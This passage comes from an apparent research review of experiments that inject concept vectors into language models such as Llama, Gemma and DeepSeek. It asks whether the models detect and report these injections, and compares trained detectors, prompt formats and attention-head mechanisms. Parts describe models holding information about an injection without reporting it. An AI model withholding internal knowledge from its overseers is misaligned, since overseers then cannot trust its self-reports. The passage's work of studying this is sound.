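The type of intervention probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Lindsey points out that models never encounter concept injection in training, so any mechanism that detects it must have developed for some other purpose. A mechanism that detects an out-of-place concept might not detect a reduction in existing activations. Trained detectors can be just as narrow. In *Steering Awareness*, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on concept vectors detected 89% of vectors made in the usual way. It detected 1% to 9% of vectors that represented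 the same concepts but were made by methods that produced quite different directions.

The result also depends on the layer and strength of the injection. In Hahami and colleagues' later tests, Llama 8B, before any special training, picked the right one of ten sentences 16.8% of the time on average across the settings they tried, but 100% of the time at the best setting. An experimenter who tried only one setting would quite likely have seen a score near chance.

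A prompt can also keep a model from showing an ability it has. Ferrara required models to reply only with a structured data object, and in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* a rigid format reduced Gemma-3-27B's detections. He also asked his question after a benchmark problem, without the explanation of injected thoughts that seems to help some models.

Finally, the positive results often come from a different question. Locating an injection and detecting whether there was one are separate skills, and detection can depend heavily on the format. When Zou and colleagues labelled the positions with letters in alphabetical order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of trials without an injection. With digits in random order, it did so on only 13% of them, yet it still located 36% of the injections.

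The study also shows how a model can contain information about an injection's location without reporting it. It traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. One or two heads in a later layer help select the position, and a larger group in the middle layers affects whether the model names any position at all. When the researchers reset the middle group to its values from a trial without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even though the later heads still carried the location.

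Testing both interventions with both questions on Llama 3.1 8B could resolve the disagreement directly. If the model locates concept vectors but not zeroed activations, the intervention explains most of the difference. If it locates both but fails both yes-or-no tests, the question explains most of it.

### What a trained detector reveals about an untrained model

Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect and name injected concepts, as Fonseca Rivera found with DeepSeek-7B. Before training, the model did both on 0.4% of trials. He then trained it on 40 concepts and tested it on 20 others, injecting each vector at a single token. At the lowest strength he tried, 40, it detected 19 of the 20 and correctly named 17 (85%). With so few concepts, the true naming rate could be anywhere from 64% to 95%. At a strength of 100, it still detected 95% of them but named only 55%, often because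 it began repeating itself.

The result shows that a network of this size can carry information from one altered token to its answer, and that what it learns extends to new concepts. The failure before training was therefore not due to a fixed limit of the architecture or to an injection too weak to leave a trace. But the result doesn't show that the untrained model detected injections and failed to report them, because training may have created the ability to detect them.

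The later experiments in *Steering Awareness* cover seven models and 121 new concepts. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 8% before training and from 43% to 96% after it. DeepSeek-7B reached only 50% detection and 39% naming under this different procedure, so the earlier 85% does not show how well trained detectors perform in general.

In these experiments, the later layers of the trained Gemma 2 9B gradually turn different injected vectors towards one shared direction, which the model uses as a sign of injection. The untrained model also transforms the vectors predictably, but towards a direction that the trained model doesn't use as that sign. Training seems to have redirected an existing process and connected it to the model's answer.

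It also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0% and made the model easier to steer into wrong answers. These changes are large enough to make the altered model a poor substitute for the original.

We learn more about the untrained model from smaller changes. Removing Gemma-3-27B's refusal direction greatly increased its detections without showing it any examples of injections, so most of the detection mechanism must already have been there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports an experiment that trained one added vector, the same for every input, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points with no increase in false positives. One fixed vector has little room to store a new detector, so this too suggests that the original model could detect much more than its answers indicated.
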